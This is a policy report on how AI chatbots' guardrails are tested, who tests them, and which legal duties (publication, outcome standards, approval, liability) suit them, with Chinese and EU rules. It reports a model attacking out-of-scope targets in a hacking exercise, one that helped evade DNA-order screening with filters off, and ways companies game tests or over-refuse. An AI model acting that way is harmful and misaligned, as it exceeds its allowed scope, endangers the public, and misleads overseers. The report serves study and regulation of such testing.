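A test applies to one version of a product under particular conditions. In September 2026, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most robust frontier model to date. According to Mowshowitz, the company had found by November that resistance to attempts to defeat the guardrails had worsened in the GPT-6.2 models, and it changed how readily they refused high-risk requests. Testing caught the problem before release, but the case shows that a newer model can be less robust than an older one.

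Small changes to the test conditions can also change the results substantially. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges and checked whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Both results are correct, but a company that could choose which one to publish would have reason to publish only the second.

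Companies also make honest mistakes. On 22 September, almost three weeks after publishing Astra's results, OpenAI corrected its scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test. Outsiders can find such errors only if they have enough detail to repeat the test.

### Red-teaming without a common standard

Red-teaming varies even more than repeatable tests do. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed how companies and researchers used the term and found it unclear what red-teaming meant or what role it could play in regulation. A company could truthfully say it had red-teamed a model after two employees had spent an afternoon on it. Feffer and Sinha considered red-teaming valuable as a broad idea but argued that treating it as a cure for every risk would "verge on security theater". They proposed a bank of questions to guide future exercises.

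Some of their criticism still applied a year later. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), based on Microsoft's experience with its own products, acknowledges many open questions about how to do red teaming. It argues for imitating real attacks on a whole product instead of testing only the model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red teaming had become too focused on technical flaws in models and is only a small part of the tools needed.

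Standards have begun to appear, but they mostly cover procedure. The US standards agency, NIST, recommended red-teaming in its voluntary 2024 guidance on generative AI but, like the AI Security Institute, set no passing score. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments, and at least one outside tester now reviews its own work against it. Such standards make it easier to see what a tester did, but they don't limit how often a guardrail may fail, though China has set pass marks.

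### Who should do the testing

The people with the best access to a model tend to be the least independent of its developer:

| Testers | Access | Independence | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Unreleased models, internal records and every layer of the guardrails | Low, since their employer controls what they publish | Very low |
| Hired or invited firms | Often special versions before release, for a limited time | Medium, since the company chooses them | Low if they keep to the agreement |
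| Government institutes | Unreleased models, in the US mostly by agreement | Free of the company's control, but open to political pressure | Low |
| Unpaid researchers | Usually only the public product | High | They may lose their accounts or face a lawsuit |

Special access can reveal problems that the public product hides. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). In one part of the test, testers asked the model for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. With all the safeguards on, the model refused every request. With the biological filters off, an early version refused only 2.1% of these requests, although earlier models had refused them all. The filters had hidden a weakness in the model's own training, which would matter if someone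 got past them or OpenAI switched them off for a trusted customer.

SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in that part of the test, even with the filters off. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. In this case, outside testing improved a guardrail without any law requiring it. But a perfect score on the same questions after a fix doesn't show that the model would refuse related requests that SecureBio hadn't tested. SecureBio controlled its own methods, yet it could do the work only because OpenAI gave it the versions it needed.

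Unpaid researchers don't need an invitation to test a chatbot, and the company can't select them for being friendly. But they often can't tell why a chatbot refused. Longpre and colleagues point out that the model, a filter or the website could have stopped the answer, and that the company may change or withdraw the model during a study. Company programmes that offer researchers better access can favour people with connections. Apollo's three days with Astra suggest that even invited testers may get less time than they need.

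A regulator would benefit from using several types of tester. A company's staff can run large tests on every version, outside firms can check their work before release, and independent researchers can look for problems that neither thought of. If the company pays for an outside audit, someone else could still choose the auditor, which would remove one source of bias.

### Protection for good-faith testers

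Independent researchers can't contribute much if they are afraid to publish. Longpre and colleagues reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Other researchers delayed their work or shared results only with close contacts. Some had an incentive to study less important problems because the serious ones were more likely to get them into trouble.

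The proposed remedy is a safe harbor, a promise of protection for people who follow agreed rules. An AI company would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing flaws (the legal part) and not to suspend accounts for such research (the technical part). Universities or nonprofits could approve the researchers so that the company couldn't favour those it likes, or the company could offer a transparent appeal to anyone whose account it suspends.

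A criminal could claim to be a researcher. Approval by a university would screen out many impostors, and the disclosure rules would help the company distinguish people who report flaws privately from those who sell them. The company could also keep the account open while it investigates and continue to block dangerous answers. Some risk would remain, particularly for research on weapons, where publishing even a well-meant finding could help an attacker.

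Existing American policy only partly protects testers. The Justice Department advised in 2022 against charging people for good-faith security research, but the policy doesn't stop a company from suing. Its definition of such research also concerns security flaws and vulnerabilities, and it is unclear whether this covers someone who checks whether a chatbot gives bad advice to a suicidal teenager. Longpre and colleagues therefore use a wider definition that includes any unwanted behaviour the company's usage policy forbids.

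The proposed safe harbor for testers is a voluntary commitment, so a company could refuse or withdraw it. A legislature could make the protection permanent and extend it to every developer. It could also address criminal liability, which no company can waive. Testing whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children, for example, may require a tester to create material that is illegal to possess.

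### What a good test can support

A single confirmed failure proves that a guardrail can fail, so tests are very good at finding problems to fix and exposing false claims. If a company advertises that its chatbot never gives minors a certain kind of answer, one reproducible counterexample refutes the claim.

Testers can also rank guardrails if they use the same requests, number of tries and grading rules for each, keep some requests secret, and report over-refusal alongside the failure rate. A ranking of complete products is more useful to the public than a ranking of models without their filters. Large differences usually remain despite some disagreement over grading, but a difference of one or two points often doesn't.

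For everyday harms, a failure rate can be a reasonable basis for a legal standard. Most people in distress are not trying to defeat a guardrail, so a realistic sample of conversations can represent them fairly well. The sample can also be a manageable size. About 60 tries without a failure are enough to put the failure rate below 5%, the most that the Youth AI Safety Institute tolerates for the gravest harms, and a few hundred tries would allow for some failures. It is harder to agree on what a good answer is and to make the test conversations long enough to resemble real ones.

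A robustness test for catastrophic misuse can show that a guardrail is weak, or that skilled testers needed far more effort to defeat it than to defeat its predecessor, but it can't show that no attacker will succeed. In a clarification six days after Astra's release, OpenAI wrote of its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A regulator could reasonably hold back a model that fails a robustness test. If the model passes, the regulator would still need its developer to watch for attacks after release.

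## Forms a legal duty can take

People who want the law to mandate testing can have very different laws in mind. One law might only make a company publish its results, while another might keep a chatbot off the market until officials agreed to its release. Most proposals use one or more of five forms:

1. Publication: the company must publish the results of its tests.
2. A duty to test: the company must carry out and document tests and reduce the risks it finds, but it has no score to reach.
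3. An outcome standard: the company must reach a stated test result.
4. Pre-release approval: the company may not release a model until a public authority consents.
5. A duty of care: the company must take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and it mostly answers for failures in court, after the harm.

We can compare these forms of duty using Juniper, an invented companion chatbot. A companion chatbot can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Juniper's maker, a small company, runs 1,000 test conversations in which the user shows signs of self-harm. Juniper gives a bad answer in 20 of them, a failure rate of 2%.

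### One failure rate under five laws

If the law only requires publication, the company has to publish its 2% failure rate and describe the test, but it can leave Juniper as it is. The regulator has to find out whether the company ran the test as described, while customers decide whether 2% is too high. A school choosing a chatbot for its pupils might well read the figures, but a lonely 15-year-old probably won't. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) warns that teenagers may gravitate to chatbots with fewer safeguards. The company could also lower its published failure rate to 0.5% by writing easier test conversations, without changing Juniper.

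A duty to test obliges the company to find out why Juniper failed. It might find, for example, that 15 of the 20 bad answers came late in long conversations. The company would then have to change something, test again and keep a record, or explain why it could not reduce the risk further. Officials would need to recognise competent testing, but they would not have to decide how many failures society should accept. The weakness of this duty is that the company could comply only on paper. It could correct the 20 conversations one by one, so that those exact messages got good answers, and truthfully report that it had fixed every failure it found.

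Under an outcome standard, what a company must do depends on the limit. Juniper already meets a limit of 5%, so its maker would not have to change anything, but a limit of 1% would force the company to improve Juniper or withdraw it. The regulator has to choose the limit, define a bad answer and require enough test conversations. If Juniper's true failure rate is 2%, it has about a 40% chance of passing a test of 100 conversations that allows one failure. With 1,000 conversations and ten failures allowed, the chance falls to about 1%. The company might also raise Juniper's score by making it answer every sad message with a hotline number and then change the subject, which would not help a user who only wanted to talk about a bad day.

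Pre-release approval requires the most knowledge from officials. Before the public has used the product, they have to judge whether 2% is acceptable, which dangers the tests miss, and what users lose while they wait. Juniper's maker could submit a very cautious version and loosen it in later updates. The authority could prevent this by reviewing every update, but a chatbot that changes every few weeks would then be under review almost all the time.

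With only a duty of care, the company decides whether 2% is good enough. If a user dies after a bad answer, a court decides whether the company took reasonable steps. Officials need to know little in advance, but the court has to work out afterwards what caused the death and what a careful company would have done. A cynical company might skip the tests so that no document shows it knew about the failures. It might also keep so little money that nobody would gain much by suing it.

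### Regulating the process or the result

Legislators have faced this choice in other industries. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three kinds of rule by the stage of a firm's work they apply to. A technology rule prescribes equipment or actions, such as a particular filter for Juniper. A performance rule sets a required result, such as a maximum failure rate. A management rule requires the firm to identify hazards, plan how to control them and check whether the controls work.

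Their advice on which to use depends on how easily the government can measure results and on how similar the firms are:

| | Firms are alike and their technology is stable | Firms differ or their technology changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Results are easy to measure** | Regulate technology or results | Regulate results |
| **Results are hard to measure** | Regulate technology | Regulate management |

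American meat safety rules are an example of management regulation. Inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, which reveals little about microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture therefore began to require meat and poultry plants to analyse the hazards at each stage of production, choose the points where they could control them, and set a limit for each point. The plants choose their own limits and don't need approval in advance. But they must keep detailed records, inspectors can take their own samples, and a plant that ships contaminated meat breaks the rules even if its plan looks good.

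Chatbot makers build their guardrails in different ways and change them often, so a law that prescribed one kind of filter would soon be out of date. The choice between regulating results and regulating management then depends on how well the harm can be measured. Nobody can measure a chatbot's harm directly, but Coglianese and Lazer also accept a substitute that tracks it closely. A guardrail's failure rate can track harm reasonably well for self-harm but not for weapons misuse. By their reasoning, an outcome standard could work for self-harm, while a duty to test fits weapons misuse better.

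Coglianese and Lazer also explain why a company might overlook a problem that it could fix cheaply. Looking for problems costs money, and managers won't pay for the search if they expect to gain little. Once a law forces Juniper's maker to search, the company may discover that most failures happen in long conversations and that a simple change prevents them. Even a publication law can have some of this effect, because the company has to collect the figures before it can post them, and its managers then learn about the 2% even if no customer does.

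A planning rule doesn't necessarily require the company to act on its plan, however. Massachusetts requires firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, and a state-authorised planner must certify each plan. The firms don't have to carry out the plans, and the public can't see them. The rule may still reduce chemical use, since a firm saves money if it finds a way to buy less. Juniper's maker might save nothing by fixing its chatbot, and could lose revenue if the fix made users spend less time with it.

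Federal rules on chemical accidents go further, and a testing law for chatbots could copy them. Plants must analyse what could go wrong, write operating procedures, certify them every year and arrange an audit every three years. Environmental inspectors can arrive unannounced to check whether a plant follows its own plan. An equivalent inspector for Juniper would read the test records and then try the chatbot from an ordinary account.

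### Cars, drugs and banks

An outcome standard does not require approval in advance. American car makers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, many of which specify crash-test results. The government then buys some of the cars, tests them, and can order a recall. Juniper's maker could likewise declare that Juniper's failure rate was below 1% and face a penalty if later tests showed otherwise. The comparison is imperfect because a car, unlike Juniper, stays much the same after it leaves the factory.

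Drug companies, by contrast, must convince the US Food and Drug Administration that a new medicine is safe and effective before they sell it. Approval makes sense when a mistake could injure many people before anyone noticed, and when the product, like a pill, stays the same after it is approved. Drug regulators also compare a medicine's benefits with its dangers. Officials who approved chatbots on failure rates alone would ignore the people chatbots help.

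The European Union's rules for banks come closest to compulsory red-teaming. Since January 2025, the most important financial institutions have had to let testers attack their live systems as real attackers would, generally at least every three years, and then plan how to fix the weaknesses. The rules set no pass mark. Banks already have a strong interest in keeping thieves out, but a chatbot maker may lose nothing when a user gets a bad answer.

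### When lawsuits work better than rules

Some people who distrust AI companies would still rather rely on lawsuits than on compulsory tests. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it by whatever method works best, and no official has to design a test. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a law journal published in 1984, based the choice between liability and regulation on four conditions:

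1. Knowledge: liability works better if companies understand the risks better than officials do.
2. Ability to pay: regulation works better if a company could cause more harm than it can pay for.
3. The chance of a suit: regulation works better if victims are unlikely to sue.
4. Administrative cost: liability is usually cheaper to run, because courts deal only with harm that has happened, while regulators deal with everyone.

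The first condition seems to favour liability, because chatbot makers have the conversation records and control every layer of the guardrails. But a company can have records without studying them, and fear of a lawsuit may discourage it from doing so. Officials can also learn a good deal from outside the company. For example, the Youth AI Safety Institute found gaps in ChatGPT's crisis referrals by using ordinary accounts.

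Some harms are much more likely than others to lead to a lawsuit. Parents who lose a child may be able to read the conversations and go to court, as Adam Raine's parents did. Someone who slowly becomes more isolated may never connect this with a chatbot, and people misled by disinformation have usually each lost too little to hire a lawyer. State attorneys general can bring some of the suits that individuals don't, since they can sue without a particular victim in their state, as Oregon did. Anyone who sues over a death may struggle to prove that a chatbot contributed to it if the person had other troubles, and the company can argue that the law protects its chatbot's answers as speech.

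A testing law imposes costs on careful companies as well as careless ones, whereas under liability a careful company may never need to go to court. This favours liability, at least for small developers of low-risk chatbots. But lawsuits over a death are expensive and can take years, and the chatbot may have changed several times before they end.

### New Jersey's strict liability bill

New Jersey bill A5607 would rely heavily on liability. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, explains that the bill would treat chatbots as consumer products and make providers responsible for injuries to users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care. It covers companion chatbots and general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT and Claude, and applies to both developers and businesses that distribute chatbots. Users could sue for their actual losses and legal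 costs, and each violation of the bill's specific requirements could bring a $5,000 penalty. A committee approved the bill 5–1 on 19 October 2026, with one member not voting, and it is now before the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

The bill's supporters want it to be clear who pays. Ross Barnes, who runs an AI consulting firm, told Giella that a customer who gets bad advice doesn't care whether a person or a model gave it. The bill would impose what lawyers call strict liability. Under the more familiar rule of negligence, a company pays only if it was careless. Another New Jersey bill, A5090, is closer to negligence. It would fine platforms $20,000 for each failure to prevent certain harmful conduct, but it gives companies a defence if they made reasonable efforts.

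Strict liability can give a company with few assets less reason to test than negligence does. Suppose Juniper has a 10% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm, and thorough testing would halve that chance at a cost of $3 million a year. Testing would then prevent $5 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth the money. The table shows how much testing saves Juniper in expected damages, depending on how much Juniper can pay. It assumes that every victim sues and that a court would consider Juniper careful if it tested.

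| Most the company can pay | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| $40 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| $20 million | $1 million | $2 million |

The company tests if doing so saves it more than $3 million. Under strict liability, testing halves the chance that the company must pay, but it still pays if harm occurs, so only the richest version of the company tests. Under negligence, the company pays nothing if it has tested, so the version with $40 million also tests. The version with $20 million doesn't test under either rule. If only half of the victims would sue, testing would save the richest version just $2.5 million under strict liability, so it would stop testing too.

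Strict liability has a different advantage. It can drive harmful products off the market. Suppose Juniper earns $4 million a year before the cost of testing. Under negligence, its maker spends $3 million on tests and keeps $1 million, while users still suffer $5 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, a maker able to pay would lose money and have to close or redesign Juniper. But the company would also have to pay for the one user Juniper failed, while earning nothing for the 50 Juniper persuaded to call a friend. It might therefore stop Juniper from discussing suicide at all, which would protect the company more than its users.

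A5607 also leaves some victims out. The liability that Giella describes concerns injury to users, so it may not help a woman whose photograph a stranger has altered, or the victim of an attack planned with a chatbot. A duty to test could cover both kinds of victim.

### Character.AI's settlement and bankruptcy

Liability can fail when the defendant runs out of money, as with Character.AI, which ran a popular app on which people talked to AI characters. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts how Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a romantic and sexual relationship with one of the characters. Early in 2026 the company settled several lawsuits accusing it of pushing teenagers to self-harm and suicide. The settlements may have brought the families money sooner than trials would have, but no court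 decided what a careful maker of companion chatbots should have done.

On 12 October 2026 the company filed for Chapter 11, a form of US bankruptcy that lets a business keep running while a court supervises its debts or its sale. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that lists high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" as causes.

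Lawsuits were probably not the main cause. Bot Mutiny gives figures from a declaration by the chief executive, first reported by the news site 404 Media. Computing alone cost $10 million a month in 2025, while total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 the company was losing $8–9 million a month. This makes the case more worrying for supporters of liability, because a company that may run out of money within a year has little reason to spend it on tests that would reduce damages due in three years.

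The company has since found buyers. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of its technology and for certain legal claims, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs is to take over the app, the brand and the AI models for more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. The two sales would therefore bring in about $45 million in cash, less than the company owed when it filed. The court is due to consider them on 7 and 8 December. The early filings that Bot Mutiny read did not address how the lawsuits would be treated.

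The sale may also free the app's new owner from old liabilities. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) examines the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November, when its bid was still $10 million. The contract required a court order freeing the buyer from liability for users' earlier conversations and did not commit the buyer to any safety rules after the sale. Character.AI says the new owner is committed to its safety standards, but this is another voluntary commitment. Under a legal duty to test, the new owner would have to test the chatbots whatever the contract said.

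There is a good argument for freeing the buyer from past users' claims. A firm that had to accept unknown claims from millions of people would offer less, or nothing, and the money from the sale goes towards paying creditors. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it would wind down the platform if it found no suitable bid. Selling the app without those claims may therefore leave more money for people it has already harmed, but investors also learn that a dangerous product can stay in use after the company that pays for its harms is gone.

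The law could deal with insolvency directly by requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy liability insurance, as drivers must (Shavell 2005). A minimum high enough to cover serious harm would keep many small developers out of the market, including careful ones. Insurance spreads the cost, and an insurer that could see Juniper's test results might charge less for a lower failure rate. If insurers could not tell careful makers from careless ones, they would have to charge both the same, and the company would lose much of its reason to be careful.

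OpenAI and Google could pay damages for individual deaths much more easily than Character.AI could. But no company could pay for the harm from an epidemic that its model had helped someone start. Shavell's condition about ability to pay therefore favours setting rules in advance for catastrophic misuse, however rich the developer is.

### Test records as evidence of care

Liability and testing can also support each other. In a negligence case, a court decides whether a company took reasonable care. A common American approach, dating back to Judge Learned Hand in 1947, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Juniper's maker could prevent $5 million of expected harm for $3 million, so skipping the tests would be careless. In practice nobody knows these numbers so precisely, but test records would help the court estimate them.

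Suppose the company found the 2% failure rate, traced most of the failures to long conversations, changed the chatbot, measured a 0.6% rate on new conversations and kept watching after release. If a user still came to harm, the records of this work would be good evidence that the company had been careful. If the company had found the 2% rate and done nothing, its test records would help the user's family by proving that it knew about the failures.

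Where no law requires testing, a company that looks for failures but can't fix them all may be worse off in court than one that never looked, which gives companies a reason not to test. A family suing the company could argue that a careful company would have tested, but it would have to prove this for each kind of harm. Under a statutory duty to test, the family would not have to prove this, and a lack of test records would itself count against the company.

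In an article published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, policy analyst Allie Maloney calls on Congress to combine a duty of care towards minors with child-safety evaluations and published results. Companies would use the evaluations and results to show they had taken reasonable care. Maloney thinks OpenAI could probably have caught the missing crisis referrals in ChatGPT for Teens under such a law. That is plausible, since the Youth AI Safety Institute found them with 201 prompts. But a general duty of care wouldn't make clear whether a sympathetic reply without a hotline number counts as a failure.

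Maloney also writes that companies have followed only half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. That overstates the evidence, because Wang and colleagues counted a commitment as kept only if there was public proof. The mistake strengthens the case for publication, since better records would have let outsiders distinguish broken commitments from those kept without public proof.

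### Why some want both

Shavell (1983) argued in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that using both regulation and liability is generally better than using either alone. In his model, regulation falls short because officials know too little, and liability falls short because some companies can't pay damages or are never sued. In the example, a duty to test would cover the version of Juniper's maker that has only $20 million, which would not test under either liability rule. Liability would still give a richer company a reason to fix dangers that officials had not thought of.

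Proposals in Congress favor different forms. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, a House Democrat presented a draft to make it easier to sue AI developers on the same day that a senior Senate Democrat presented a framework for catastrophic risks.

Companies can fairly object that they would pay for both the tests and the lawsuits. This objection is partly answered by the fact that a testing rule can be less demanding when liability backs it. The rule could require a few well-chosen tests from everyone and leave the courts to deal with companies that ignored dangers particular to their own products. The objection is stronger for a small developer, which pays for the tests whether or not its chatbot ever harms anyone.

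Companies would also want to know how much a good test result protects them in court. A legislature could make it a complete defence, a presumption that the other side can rebut, or simply one piece of evidence. A complete defence gives companies the most certainty and the strongest reason to pass, but it makes any flaw in the test much more serious. If Juniper passed a test of short conversations and then failed a user after three months of nightly talks, the user's family would have no claim. Under American car law, by contrast, a maker that meets the federal safety standards can generally still be sued over a defect. For chatbots, a presumption may be the better compromise. The company would get credit for honest testing, and the family could still win by showing that the company knew of a danger the test had missed.

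## Testing rules in China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

China, the European Union and the United Kingdom all regulate AI chatbots, but only China has a national pass mark for their answers. The EU requires the makers of the most capable models to attack them in tests, and lets the makers decide how much risk is acceptable. British law covers only some chatbots and requires their providers to assess risks, without prescribing a test.

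| | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What companies must examine** | A public chatbot's answers on 31 risks | The most capable models, for dangers to society at large | The risk of illegal content on services the law covers |
| **Who does it** | The company, and then the regulator | The company, usually with outside evaluators if it has signed the EU's code | The company |
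| **When** | Before launch and after important updates | Before release and for as long as the model is on the market | Before significant changes, with regular reviews |
| **Mark** | At least 90% safe answers, plus marks for refusals | The company sets its own | None |
| **After a failure** | No registration, or suspension of the service | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue |

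### How a chatbot reaches the Chinese market

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures on generative AI with six other agencies in July 2023. The measures took effect that August and apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a company that uses a model only in-house is exempt. Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register with the regulator. Officials have interpreted this broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots. A company must wait for its registration before launching publicly, so the system works much like pre-release approval.

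If the chatbot produces illegal content after launch, the company must stop the output, correct the model and tell the authorities. Regulators can order further corrections, and can suspend the service if the company refuses to make them or the case is serious.

The Interim Measures did not specify a test. A national standards committee supplied one in early 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, described the document as a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. It already called for one bank of test questions on harmful content and another on refusals, according to an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The current version is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025.

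DeepSeek and Alibaba helped draft the national standard, along with universities, state laboratories and a research institute of the police ministry. Neither company signed the Seoul commitments, so a company's voluntary commitments can be a poor guide to the rules it works under at home.

The standard's 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and five are commercial, such as the theft of trade secrets. Another seven concern other people's rights, including their health, privacy and likeness. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information and psychological counselling.

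Advice on self-harm would presumably count as endangering someone's health. Biological weapons and cyberattacks are not listed separately, although a catch-all entry covers content that other laws prohibit. The standard therefore mainly tests everyday content, and several of its political entries could be criticized as censorship. A government could use the same method with a different list.

### What the Chinese marks allow

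The State Administration for Market Regulation standard describes three sets of questions, which the company is to update at least once a month:

| Questions | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Mark | Failures allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to draw out unsafe answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers are safe | 100 |
| The chatbot should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% | 15 |
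| The chatbot should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses at most 5% | 15 |

A company that used all 500 questions in each refusal bank could fail 25 in each and still pass. People grade one sample and software grades another, and both results must reach the 90% mark.

The 90% figure is a requirement in the main text, while the two refusal marks are in an appendix "for reference". The State Administration for Market Regulation classes the whole standard as recommended, so a company that ignores it does not automatically break the law. The standard still matters for registration, because a company needs some way to convince the regulator that its chatbot is safe.

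The 90% mark may be less lenient than it looks, because the standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. If 100 of 1,000 answers may contain illegal or harmful material, a chatbot with a million risky conversations a day could produce 100,000 bad answers. A filter that caught nine in ten of them would cut the rate that users see to 1%. The Youth AI Safety Institute's results for ChatGPT came from the finished product, so they can't be compared directly with the mark.

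Averaging the score across all risks is a bigger weakness. The question bank needs at least 50 questions on each political or discriminatory risk, but only 20 on each of the others, including danger to health. If a bank of 2,000 had only 20 questions on one risk, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. A chatbot could get all ten wrong and use up only a tenth of the failures it is allowed. A separate pass mark for each serious risk would prevent this. In December 2025 the internet regulator proposed additional rules for chatbots that imitate human companionship. These would require a person to take over a conversation when a user talked of suicide.

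The samples are large enough to catch a poor chatbot most of the time. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 7% on questions it should refuse has about a 10% chance of passing a 300-question test. One with a true rate of 4%, which meets the standard, has about a 15% chance of failing by chance. These error rates are tolerable for everyday harms, but a test of this size can't establish that failures are very rare.

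The standard's test also offers little evidence about determined attackers. Testers sample questions, but the standard doesn't specify how many times to try each one or how to respond to a refusal. Instead, providers are to monitor for malicious inputs and set a limit after which they suspend users who keep entering illegal or "unhealthy" material. That may discourage a casual user, but someone with several accounts can continue.

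China's limit on over-refusal may be the most useful idea for other countries. The test questions that a chatbot is expected to answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health, so a company can't pass by having its chatbot avoid every sensitive subject. Although the answers still have to be acceptable to the state, a law on self-harm could use a similar limit to stop companies from making chatbots that won't discuss suicide at all.

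Because companies write their own question banks, they could also train a model on questions very similar to those in its test. Monthly updates make this harder only if the new questions are really different. The regulator can avoid this problem by asking its own questions.

### Effects on Chinese releases

Chatbots have still reached the Chinese market under the registration requirement. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services, 238 of them that year. These figures don't include companies that gave up or never applied, so they can't show how many services the requirement has kept off the market.

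The process can be slow and opaque. In July 2024 an employee of a Chinese AI company told the Financial Times that its model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear. The company consulted its peers, adjusted the model and passed on the second attempt, but the process took months. This single anonymous account doesn't establish a typical delay, but it suggests that a published pass mark gives companies less certainty than one might expect if officials also run tests whose contents they keep secret.

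Officials can also withhold approval for reasons other than safety. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that China's regulator was holding up AI features from Apple and Alibaba, and linked the delay to the trade dispute with the United States. If so, better guardrails would not have ended the delay. Any country that lets officials block a release takes on some of this risk.

It is hard to say whether the marks have made Chinese chatbots safer, because the regulator publishes the names of registered services but not their scores. The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre gave some reason for doubt in September 2025, when it found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common method of attack, compared with 8% for American models. The centre ran the model on its own servers, without the filters around DeepSeek's app, and China's national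 standard had not yet taken effect. Still, a country can have a detailed content test and a model that readily complies with malicious requests under attack, because content tests and attack tests measure different things.

In a note to its translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation text, CSET called it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given "cutthroat competition" and how quickly Chinese companies release new models. A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks must repeat its own safety assessment after each important update, and officials would struggle to check all of these assessments.

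### The European duty of adversarial testing

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to test them, but does not set a score the models must reach. The Act calls these "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, and to carry out and document adversarial testing, the Act's term for red-teaming. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

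These duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027.

Article 55 doesn't specify which attacks to try or how many may succeed. Much of the detail comes from a code of practice that independent experts drew up and the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the code must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. The company sets and explains its own criteria for acceptable risk, and promises to go ahead with a model only if the risk meets them.

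This resembles the Seoul commitments, in which companies also chose their own thresholds, but the code adds more outside checking. A signatory generally has to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a suitable evaluator. It also sends a report on the model's risks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, normally before release. The company doesn't need the office's agreement to release the model.

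Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 55 is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the signatories the Commission listed in August 2025. Meta declined to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers testing. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in another way and can expect more questions from the AI Office. Signing therefore gives a company a clearer route to compliance, but doesn't protect it if it does the tests badly.

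Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duty. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore challenge a company that has set its own standard too low, which nobody could do under the Seoul commitments.

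### Everyday harms outside Article 55

Article 55 does not clearly cover most of the failures that outside testers have found in chatbots. A systemic risk has to come from the advanced capabilities of the most powerful models and significantly affect the EU as a whole. A chatbot does not need those capabilities to help one teenager write a suicide note. The four risks that signatories of the code must always examine do not include self-harm advice, sexual roleplay with minors or fake nude images. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, which might include damage to public mental health, but they make the first judgement on whether a risk qualifies.

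The code's fourth risk partly covers disinformation. It includes using a model to manipulate large populations, but not an isolated false answer about the news. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but took on a related duty when it signed the code a few months later.

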